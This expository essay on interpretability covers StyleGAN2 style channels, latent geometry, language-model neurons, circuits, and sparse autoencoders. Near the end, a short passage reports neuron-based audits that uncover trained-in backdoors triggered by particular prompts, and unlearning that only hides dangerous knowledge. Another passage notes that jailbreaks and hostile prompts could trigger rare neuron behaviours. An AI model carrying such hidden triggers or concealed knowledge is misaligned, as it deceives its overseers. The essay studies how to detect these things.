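Scores from the two tests are not comparable, because the tests use different pictures and the second covers only 25 attributes. StyleSpace scored highest in both, as we would expect if its axes are special. But the scores cover only attributes on the list. Necklaces were too rare to include, so a channel that changed both hair colour and necklaces would be scored as if it changed only hair colour.

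Wu and colleagues looked for channels without using a list of attributes, by checking where in the picture each channel acts. They calculated how strongly each pixel would respond to a small change in a channel, and compared the most responsive area with regions such as hair or mouth. They counted a channel as locally active if the same region matched best in most of 1,000 pictures and the second most frequent region matched best at most half as often.

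| Model | Channels that scale feature maps | Locally active | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 | 30.9% |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 | 15.3% |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 | 7.8% |

The face model's other 3,040 channels help to convert feature maps into colours. None of them had a local effect.

Some channels control very specific features. Four ear channels, for example, separately adjust whether the ear is visible, its shape and whether it has an earring. However, a channel can act in only one region and still have no effect that a person could name. Wu and colleagues judged by eye which of the most localised channels were meaningful, and they acknowledge that there is no objective way to decide. Across nine regions of the face pictures, they accepted 37 of the top 45 channels (82%), 62 of the top 90 (69%) and 103 of the top 180 (57%). These counts leave out about nine-tenths of the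 locally active channels.

### From discovery to test: the gray-hair channel

Channel 286 of layer 11 shows how a channel gets its label. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 generated faces that a classifier rated as strongly gray-haired and compared their style channels with those of ordinary faces. For each channel, they calculated

relevance = |average difference from ordinary faces| / spread of that difference among the examples

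with differences measured in standard deviations. If a channel is 2 standard deviations higher than usual in gray-haired faces, with a spread of 0.5, its relevance is 4. If it is only 0.3 higher, with a spread of 1, its relevance is 0.3. Channel 286 ranked first. The researchers tried the top 30 channels by hand, and this was the only one they accepted as a control for gray hair. The pixels it affected also overlapped heavily with the hair and not with the mouth.

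The same procedure, applied to 26 attributes, found at least one single-channel control for 16 of them. The other ten included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", which tend to occur with other visible attributes. For example, the procedure found separate channels for wrinkles, glasses and gray hair, but no single channel for youth.

The match between channels and labels was not always one to one. The same channel ranked first for both black hair and blond hair, presumably because it darkens hair in one direction and lightens it in the other. "Hair lightness" might be a better label for it than either. Eight channels controlled different kinds of bangs, and the channel for earrings also changed apparent gender.

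To test the labels, Wu and colleagues introduced a measure called Attribute Dependency. They took 3,000 generated faces with little or no gray hair and adjusted the channel until the gray-hair classifier's score changed by a set amount. Then they measured how much the scores for other attributes had changed, in standard deviations. The average of these changes is mean-AD and the largest is max-AD.

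The gray-hair channel had a lower mean-AD than the gray-hair directions from GANSpace and InterFaceGAN, a method that needs about 20,000 labelled examples per direction. In the pictures shown, GANSpace's direction also aged the rest of the face and InterFaceGAN's added wrinkles, while the channel seemed to change only the hair. The results for lipstick and gender were similar.

This is good evidence that the channel has few side effects, but it does not show that the label holds on every face. The researchers used only faces on which the search produced the required change for all three methods, so a channel that had no effect on some faces, as "wrinkles" had none on children, would not be rated lower for it. The classifiers are also imperfect. Wu and colleagues report that the gray-hair classifier may recognise gray hair on a man but miss it on a woman, which is why they measured changes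 in its score instead of its classifications.

In a follow-up, *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation* (2021), Wang, Chen and colleagues found that a single channel may change several attributes or make only part of the intended change. One channel added a goatee to only part of the chin area because the feature map it scaled was inactive in the rest. They had to change several channels and the feature maps themselves to get a full goatee. A group of channels may therefore be the best unit for editing.

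### Directions that depend on the starting point

A direction could also have different meanings in different parts of a latent space. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested this for W in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* by measuring how W curves. The mapping network bends the flat space Z, so the vectors w it produces form a curved surface inside W. A long straight step can leave this surface and reach a point that the synthesis network never received in training.

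At any point z, small steps in some directions change w a lot and others barely change it. The matrix of these rates of change is the Jacobian. A standard decomposition of it gives pairs of directions uᵢ in Z and vᵢ in W, with

J·uᵢ = σᵢ·vᵢ

so that a small step along uᵢ moves w along vᵢ, by σᵢ times the length of the step. The directions vᵢ with the largest σᵢ are the main ways in which w can vary near that point.

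If W were flat, these directions would be the same everywhere. Suppose the main direction is (1, 0) at one point and (0.6, 0.8) at another, so the angle between them is about 53 degrees. The researchers use two measures of this difference. The projection metric is the sine of the angle, here 0.8. For sets of several directions, it is the sine of the largest angle between the two sets. The other measure is the square root of the sum of all the squared angles.

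Choi and colleagues compared the main directions at 1,000 pairs of nearby points and 1,000 pairs of random points. By both measures, the directions were similar at nearby points and much less similar at random ones, though still more alike than completely random directions. W therefore has some directions that roughly hold everywhere, which is why GANSpace works at all, but the agreement is limited.

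Long steps, of length 12, badly damaged the faces when they followed GANSpace's directions or those of another method that uses the same fixed directions for all pictures. The faces stayed realistic when the steps followed the local directions.

The geometry shows that the main directions of variation change from place to place in the latent space. This alone does not prove that meanings change, because a fixed direction could keep its meaning while other directions became more important. The evidence about meaning comes from images in which local directions gave cleaner edits, for example adding glasses without also raising the head. The researchers found many of these examples by searching for them.

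BigGAN, another generator, gives more direct examples. Härkönen and colleagues found a direction that could look like winter for one class of object and like night for another, though "bluer" describes both changes. In *LatentCLR* (2021), Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues compared fixed directions with directions that a small network calculates from each z. Fixed directions were enough to zoom, rotate and remove the background, but the researchers consider them the most limited option because they ignore the starting picture. One direction learned from pictures of bulbuls, a kind of bird, made the bird sit on a branch but made a bulldog sit down or stand up.

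### What pictures alone cannot reveal

People or classifiers supplied the names in all these studies. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that pictures alone are not enough to identify the meaningful axes.

Suppose that two independent, normally distributed numbers determine a face: z1 sets hair colour and z2 sets the smile. Define two new numbers:

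y1 = (z1 + z2) / √2

y2 = (z1 − z2) / √2

y1 and y2 are also independent and normally distributed. A second generator could take y1 and y2, convert them back to z1 and z2, and draw the same face. It would produce the same pictures equally often, but raising y1 by 1 would raise both z1 and z2 by 0.71, changing the hair and the smile together. However many pictures we looked at, we couldn't tell which pair of numbers is the "real" one.

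The theorem applies to any list z of two or more independent numbers with a probability density. This includes uniformly distributed numbers, for which a rotation that mixed them would change the distribution. Infinitely many reversible functions f give f(z) the same distribution as z, yet make each number in f(z) depend on every number in z almost everywhere. The pictures alone can't show whether they were made from z or f(z), so even if a method that uses only pictures finds axes that perfectly match one, those axes mix together the numbers in the other.

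This also explains why statistical independence is not enough to give each component a single meaning. Härkönen and colleagues found that GANSpace's components are very nearly independent, yet the second still mixes head rotation with gender.

The theorem doesn't apply when a method has information beyond the pictures themselves, such as labels or known relations between pictures (the order of frames in a video, for example). Restricting the generator can also help. If each observation is a weighted sum of independent factors that are not normally distributed, an older result shows that a method can recover the factors. StyleGAN2 is far from linear, so that result does not cover it, but its design does favour some axes because each style channel scales one feature map.

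The theorem is therefore compatible with meaningful channels in StyleSpace, but it implies that the design and training procedure must have favoured those axes, and that only a test can show whether they match human concepts. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models of a different type, using six methods meant to produce meaningful axes. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers could not identify the good models without labels.

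### A control is not an explanation

The gray-hair channel is a readable control because a person can predict roughly how changing it will alter the picture. Explaining the generator would also require explaining how it makes gray hair when nobody intervenes, and we learn much less about that from the channel.

In ordinary use, the generator calculates all 9,088 style channels from the 512 numbers in w, so in general no change in w will move one channel and leave the others alone. Changing only one channel therefore puts the generator in a state it would not normally reach. Experiments with real photographs suggest that this matters. When Wu and colleagues searched for settings that would reproduce a photograph, searching all the style channels freely gave the closest copies but the least natural edits. Searching in W gave poorer copies that were easier to edit.

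Describing a control by its effect also leaves out the steps between the change and its result. The description "turns on doors", for example, omits the effect of later layers. In the door experiments, these layers determine a door's size and style and can prevent it from appearing at all.

People can improve a generator without knowing what its units compute. Bau and colleagues looked through the pictures that most activated each of 512 units and in about ten minutes picked out 20 units associated with visible flaws. Switching these off reduced a standard measure of the difference between generated and real pictures from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units gave 43.17. People judged the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time. The label "causes flaws" was enough to make this repair, though it doesn't explain how any of the units produces a flaw.

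## How much of a language model can be read from its neurons?

The gray-hair channel in StyleGAN2 was fairly easy to test because anyone can see its effect in a picture. A neuron in a language model is harder to test because it adds a list of numbers to the residual stream, and nobody can read that list by eye. In 2026, however, researchers at Transluce, Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire, where Cammarata works, reported that neurons in current language models are much more readable than earlier studies suggested. They have good evidence of this for strong activations on ordinary text, but much less for weak activations, unusual text, and what happens when hundreds of thousands of neurons act together.

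### Gates and poles

Each neuron in the toy network computes one weighted sum. Recent models such as OLMo, Llama and Gemma use gated neurons, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) notes. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums and multiplies them together, after putting one of them through a nonlinear function. In the version called SwiGLU, the activation is

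a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

where x is the residual stream's vector for the current token, rescaled to a standard size, and g and u are two lists of weights. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth relative of ReLU. SiLU(3) is 2.86 and SiLU(−3) is −0.14. Four cases are possible:

| g·x (the gate) | u·x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

The gate is open in the first two rows and almost closed in the other two. A large activation therefore requires an open gate, and the sign of u·x determines whether it is positive or negative. These two signs, the neuron's poles, correspond to different inputs, so Transluce wrote a separate label for each.

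The neuron then adds a·w to the stream, where a is its activation and w is its fixed output vector. According to Shone and Dunlap, the gate of the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is open only when a is negative, so the neuron adds a negative multiple of w. A researcher who looked only at w would get the direction of its effect backwards.

Comparing the direction a neuron detects with the direction it adds gives a rough idea of what the neuron does. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* measured the cosine between the two in 12 models. The median was positive in the early layers, where neurons therefore tend to strengthen what they detect, and negative in the last layers, where they tend to weaken it.

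### Two hundred neurons for one choice

A circuit is a small set of units and connections that together produce a given behaviour. Researchers can look for circuits in an MLP layer using either its activations, one per neuron, or its output vector. Each entry of the output vector mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer (14,336 in Llama 3.1 8B). Earlier work that compared neurons with other units used the output vector. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the activations and got circuits about 100 times smaller.

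They think this is because the activations have a privileged basis, which the output vector lacks. The units in the BERT study were also entries of an output vector, so that study is weaker evidence against MLP neurons than it first appears.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The athlete that the managers", it should prefer "like" to "likes". Arora and colleagues measured m, the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. For each of four sentence patterns, they did the following:

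- They took 300 pairs of sentences that differ only in number, such as "The parents" and "The parent". For each neuron, they multiplied the difference between its two activations by an estimate of how strongly m responds to that neuron.
- They kept the neurons with the largest results as the circuit.
- They fixed all other MLP neurons at their average activations and let the rest of the model, including its attention layers, run normally.
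- They measured m on 40 new pairs.

They then calculated a faithfulness score:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit active − m with all neurons at their averages) / (m in the intact model − m with all neurons at their averages)

Suppose the right verb leads by 4 points in the intact model, by 0.5 when every neuron is fixed at its average, and by 3.8 when only the circuit works normally. The circuit restores 3.3 of the 3.5 points lost, so its score is 3.3 / 3.5 = 0.94. To measure a second score, completeness, researchers fix only the circuit's neurons at their averages, which should remove the preference for the right verb.

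A circuit of about 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons, or about 0.04%, was nearly perfect on both scores. Part of the success came from RelP, a better way of estimating each neuron's contribution, which treats the model as linear around the current sentence. With RelP, neuron circuits were as small as circuits built with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a long list.

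This kind of faithfulness concerns a single number, m, so it is narrower than what an explanation of the whole network would need. Fixing the other neurons at their averages also preserves whatever the test sentences have in common, so the 200 neurons that explain how the model chooses between two verb forms may not explain why it predicts a verb at all.

A list of neurons also leaves out how they affect one another. To study this, Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections on each example. They needed to keep about 100,000 of these to get a faithfulness score above 80%. Nobody could follow that many connections, although a person could read 200 neuron labels in about half an hour at ten seconds each.

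### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The same researchers also studied a two-step task. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, Austin. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their method found 257 neurons that contributed to the answer. Using Transluce's labels, they picked out 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, which they called "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

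They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's name. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. Scaling the sixth group, "state", did not change the top answer.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group, labeled as firing on "is" in text about state capitals, had a large effect on its own. Changing its activation made the model name the state instead of the capital in most of 50 questions of this type. Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL in which changing one neuron changed the answer, but this neuron shows that their result does not hold for all models and tasks.

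The labels would have been hard to use without the circuit, though. One neuron in the "Dallas" group has a label mainly about Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has a label about words ending in "un". Each label makes sense once a reader knows what the neuron does in this calculation, but neither would lead someone to expect the neuron there.

A bigger problem is that Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons, about 9% of the circuit, by hand because their descriptions were particularly meaningful. They had also excluded 12 other neurons manually. Their analysis shows that readable neurons take part in the calculation, but not that the other 234 are readable. They also say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

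*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory study that took about 20 hours, makes the same point about hand-picked neurons. It looked at all 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and found most of them hard to interpret. They were active above a threshold on 10–25% of tokens. Neurons with a large influence on the model's answer were clearer, with an average peak of 7.95 standard deviations, compared with 4.13 for all neurons. But the measure of influence includes the size of the activation, so it already favours neurons with high peaks.

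### The 90% estimate

Circuits reveal only the neurons that matter for a chosen task. Cammarata and colleagues tried to estimate how many neurons are readable in general. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of Qwen3-8B, they sorted neuron poles as follows:

| Share of poles | Result |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
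| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

The 90% is a share of poles, so the share of neurons with a single job must be lower. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons would have a different job at each pole. The 2–4% in the last row is a small share, but in a model with as many neurons as Qwen3-8B it would be about 18,000 to 35,000 poles.

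Cammarata says the result depends on the layer, on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as "one thing", such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one thing or two. The team examined smaller samples more closely and found that about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted. This is an easier standard than doing one thing, since a neuron that does three related things would meet it.

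Mistakes can also make neurons look harder to explain than they are. The audit tool listed some "unrelated jobs" for the *Titanic* neuron, but in many of these cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata regards the 90% as a rough guide, and says it is in the essay partly because early reviewers wanted a number.

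The figure is far higher than earlier ones. Cammarata recalls that the GPT-2 XL project counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an Anthropic study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. But the comparison is between different models, tools and standards. The GPT-2 XL labels had to predict activations from token to token, while the audit's standard is whether a pole has one main job.

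Some researchers were unconvinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the picture of interpretability. Cammarata accepted that some people had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

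### Firings, modes and descriptions

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues published more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, the MLP neurons of each layer form groups called experts, and a router activates only a few of them for each token. According to inneratom-ai, the chosen experts have a total of 4,096 neurons per layer. A shared expert is also always active.

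For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations among those 4,096 and set the other 92.2% to zero. They left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. An increase of that size would raise a loss of 2.00 to 2.06 and lower the typical probability the model gives to the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

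They found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so they concentrated on these strong firings. For each one, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected. They then grouped firings with similar causes and effects into "modes". Two passages that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the same neurons are involved.

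Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One exception, a neuron for Colorado, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Modes are a better way to count a neuron's jobs than the topics of its top excerpts, because they rely less on an observer's idea of what belongs together. The number of modes still depends on how similar two firings must be to be grouped together.

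AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Detection: a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text.
- Simulation: a model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to recover after removing the neuron.
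- Writing new text: a model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation test, like the ablation score for GPT-2 XL labels, takes a neuron's effect into account. The 73% is a share of the damage that could be recovered, which may be less than the total. If removing a neuron caused 10 units of damage and at most 8 were recoverable, the simulation would recover about 5.8.

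The new texts are good evidence that the descriptions identify something that makes the neurons fire. If a label were based on a coincidence in the top excerpts, a new text based on that label would be unlikely to make the neuron fire more strongly than any of those excerpts did. But like the test with generated pictures in image classifiers, this test does not look for other things that make the neuron fire.

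### What neurons add

Shone and Dunlap instead read what neurons add to the stream. They used the Jacobian lens, which was introduced in the Transformer Circuits Thread. The lens links each token in a model's vocabulary to a direction inside the model. If a neuron's vector points along the direction for "John", the neuron pushes the model towards that name.

Using this method, they found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This partly addresses the worry that the same vector could have a different effect in each context. If meanings changed from layer to layer, a reader would have to interpret the outputs separately for each one.

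Facts are spread over many neurons, so researchers usually have to change a lot of neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. But Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be readable even when it is distributed.

The result depends on the lens, which finds internal representations that a model could readily put into words. It may therefore miss an effect that no word expresses, such as a change in what a later attention layer attends to. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also point out that the lens averages over many text positions, some noisy enough to spoil the average. Their improved version works mostly by discarding the groups of positions that give poor readings. Errors like these could hide a second concept or make one appear where there is none.

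### How many neurons does one token need?

Tigges and colleagues tested only one model to see how many activations it could do without. inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every neuron runs on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. inneratom-ai let loss rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within that limit.

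The share of neurons needed fell as models grew. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose:

| Family | Increase in model size | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B (100-fold) | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B (23-fold) | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
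| OLMo | 1B to 7B (7-fold) | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B (4-fold) | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In every family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than model size. Some of the increase may occur because larger models tend to have a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise in loss allows them less extra error in absolute terms. At ten seconds per label, reading the labels of the neurons behind one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would still take a person almost 800 hours.

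This result is consistent with the 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement because the two studies measured different things. Arora and colleagues kept the neurons that decide between two verb forms and held the others at their averages on similar sentences. inneratom-ai kept the neurons that matter for predicting any next token and set the others to zero, which removes everything they contribute, including what they contribute to every sentence. Explaining the choice between two verb forms can take hundreds of neurons, while explaining the whole prediction takes hundreds of thousands.

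inneratom-ai also questions how far the 92.2% depends on the design of the model. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert out of the count. With it included, their rule keeps about 18% of the neurons that run on each token, which implies that the shared expert has about 500 neurons per layer. If all the running neurons compete for a place in a single ranking, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same loss. That is about 550 per layer instead of 320, and it is still a much smaller share than in the Gemma 3 models.

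The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends an expert mostly one kind of token, the expert's neurons will seem to respond only to that kind, because researchers see them run on little else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

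These counts help explain how researchers can reach such different conclusions about the whole model from the same neurons. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center believes researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Researchers have no agreed way to measure this, but someone could have a good label for 90% of the poles and still understand very little of how hundreds of thousands of neurons produce one word.

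### What weak firings might hide

The descriptions by Tigges and colleagues are most accurate when a neuron fires strongly. They are much less accurate when its activation is between its 3rd and 97th percentiles, which is 94% of the time.

Removing weak activations has only a small effect on the loss, which suggests that this gap does not matter much. But the loss is an average over a lot of text, so it can hide rare failures. Suppose again that the loss is 2.00, so that a 2.9% rise is 0.058. The average would rise by about that much if removing the weak activations added 10 to the loss on one token in about 170 and had no effect on the rest. On each affected token, the right answer would become about 22,000 times less likely. Nobody has shown that the damage is distributed like this, but the average alone cannot rule it out, and a safety researcher may be looking for this kind of rare failure.

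Small activations appear to matter for reasoning. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which occur when both of a neuron's weighted sums are negative, as in the last row of the table of gated activations. These are small because the gate is almost closed, so a rule that keeps only the largest activations tends to discard them.

Many small contributions can also add up. Suppose each of the 3,776 discarded activations is one-twentieth the size of each of the 320 strong ones, and the neurons' output vectors have equal lengths and unrelated directions. The combined vector of the weak contributions would then typically be about 17% as long as that of the strong ones, and longer if the weak contributions pointed in similar directions.

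Weak activations could also help decide between superposition and recursive generalization. Tests that set these activations to zero, or that score descriptions only on strong activations, cannot provide this evidence.

### Random text is an easy comparison

The 95% detection accuracy also depends on which passages the judge had to tell apart. A passage about Colorado is easy to distinguish from random text, which is rarely about anything similar. Passages about Utah or a Colorado sports team would be a harder test of whether "Colorado" is the right description or only close to it. EleutherAI's test is harder in another way, because it includes passages from all levels of a neuron's activation.

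An accuracy of 95% can also be less useful than it sounds when strong firings are rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is wrong about 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest. It would correctly pick out 95 of the 100, but it would also pick out 4,995 of the other 99,900, so the neuron would fire strongly in only about 2% of the passages it picked. That share would be much higher if the judge made fewer mistakes on passages where the neuron doesn't fire strongly, but a single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake.

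Testing one neuron at a time also does not show how well the simulations would work together. A simulation that recovers 73% of the recoverable damage from removing one neuron may be good enough while every other neuron works normally. If researchers replaced all the neurons in a layer with simulations, the errors could cancel out or accumulate, and the next layer would receive inputs that it never receives in the intact model. Replacing the whole layer would test more directly whether the descriptions together explain what the layer does.

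### Text that nobody has tested

In a reply to Goodfire's work, testingthewaters argues that the choice of test documents is the most important issue. The post names several kinds of text on which it would like to see neuron descriptions tested:

- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
- nonsense made of random words
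- glitch tokens, which are tokens that make a model behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents to which developers give special weight in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

The BERT study gives good reason to take this objection seriously, since three datasets produced three unrelated labels for the same unit. Tigges and colleagues used 10 billion tokens, far more than those datasets contain, and a collection that large should include many kinds of ordinary writing. But its size does not help with prompts designed to be unlike anything in it. The tornado mode of the Colorado neuron was rare in the text they studied, but a hostile prompt could trigger a rare mode often.

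testingthewaters also proposes a simple standard: an explanation of a model's behaviour should be more informative than reading the prompt. For an ordinary question about Texas, a list of Texas neurons may fail this test, because the prompt already makes it obvious that the model will use what it knows about Texas.

Shone and Dunlap provide some evidence that neurons can meet the standard. They compared models' neurons before and after extra training. This helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden in the models, including backdoors, which appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They also examined models that had undergone "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how.

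Results were mixed in more routine uses. Neurons chosen by their labels and effects detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons' output vectors to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. All of these uses need only a few well-chosen neurons, so they can succeed even if most of the others have poor descriptions.

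## Would a different choice of unit give a complete account?

Neurons are only one way of dividing a network into parts. If a neuron's label is vague or incomplete, the neuron may be the wrong unit, and other parts might be easier to describe. Researchers have looked for better parts by training a second network to rewrite or imitate the first network's activations, by splitting up the first network's weights, and by training new networks that are meant to be readable from the start.

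### Rewriting activations as features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a layer's activations as a mixture of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call each direction a feature because they hope it stands for something the network represents, though they still have to test this. If x is the list of activations, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ·(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d·f + b_d

The first line works out how active each feature is. The second uses those values to reconstruct the activations. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, with a length of 1. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

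loss = average of |x − x̂|² + λ·Σ fᵢ

The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total activity of the features. Without the penalty, an SAE with more features than neurons could simply copy its input.

Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and the biases are zero. An SAE could use one feature per neuron, with a penalty of 7λ. It could also use a single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) with activation 5, which gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the single feature if this combination is common. The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly wrong. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the feature's activation is 4.9 instead of 5.

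In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs of several sizes on 8 billion sets of activations and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features. They set aside 168 features that never fired on 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million.

One of the researchers then rated features and neurons on a scale from 0 to 14, without knowing which was which. The rating covered how confident the researcher was in an explanation and how specific and consistent it was, including whether it fitted the effect on the model's output. The ratings covered all levels of activation, not only the strongest. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The gap was smaller in an automated test, in which the language model Claude used a description to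 judge which words a feature or neuron makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

One feature responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in this script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way, and the one that follows the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

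These neurons belong to one very small model. Results from Tigges and colleagues and from Arora and colleagues suggest that features may have less of an advantage over neurons in current models.

### What was neuron 472 doing?

A researcher could explain what the one-layer model's MLP layer did on a given sentence by listing the active features, what in the sentence triggered each one, and which words each made more likely. Added together, the features' effects account for most of the layer's output.

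The list is much less useful if the same person asks what neuron 472 was doing. The neuron's activation is roughly a weighted sum over all the active features, and the weights have no obvious meaning. The Arabic feature alone has weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons. In a replication published alongside the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda found that 4% of features were each well accounted for by a single neuron, another 4% by two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92% were spread over many neurons.

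It is debatable whether this matters. The rest of the model receives only what the neurons add to the residual stream, which has 128 dimensions in this model, so some differences among the 512 activations are lost. Someone who wants to know what the layer contributes can ignore individual neurons. But an SAE replaces the network's units with a different set rather than providing a readable explanation of every original unit.

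### What the features leave out

When the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, the one-layer model keeps 79% of the benefit it gets from its MLP layer. With 131,072 features, it keeps 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn that these percentages may overstate how well the method works, because they are measured against removing the layer altogether and because the remaining error probably consists of a very large number of rare features.

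A harsher measure is the share of training compute recovered. A model's loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a small increase in loss can return a model to the performance it had much earlier in training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on GPT-4. Researchers replaced one layer's activations with their reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million features, and GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training.

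The features an SAE finds also depend on how many it has. In the one-layer model, an SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 features had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. The third feature was a discovery, since nobody had expected the model to make that distinction. But one of the larger SAEs had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics.

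The penalty encourages such features whether or not the network uses them. Suppose the two numbers in the earlier example stand for two separate properties, "the word is 'the'" and "the text is about physics". A combined feature still reduces the penalty from 7λ to 5λ, so training would merge them. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they think the model probably does treat some of these combinations as distinct, because that allows sharper predictions about the next word.

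In a related problem called absorption, a specific feature sometimes fires in place of a general one. For example, an SAE may have a feature for words that start with L and another for "lion". When the text contains "lion", only the "lion" feature fires. The label "starts with L" then has exceptions that nobody could guess from the label. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested SAEs for Google's Gemma models and found more absorption in SAEs with longer feature lists and fewer features active at once.

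### Different lists from the same network

If SAEs uncovered the network's own features, two training runs on the same activations should find the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights between runs. They counted a feature as shared if the other run had a close counterpart, with a cosine of at least 0.7 for both the direction it detects and the direction it adds. For an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only 30% of their features. For a smaller model, Pythia 160M, two runs shared 42%, and even with nine runs, about 35% of the features in one run appeared in none of the others.

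Many of the unshared features are readable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a judge model scored its description 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other run has a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responds to characters inside longer, often non-English words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of what the model uses.

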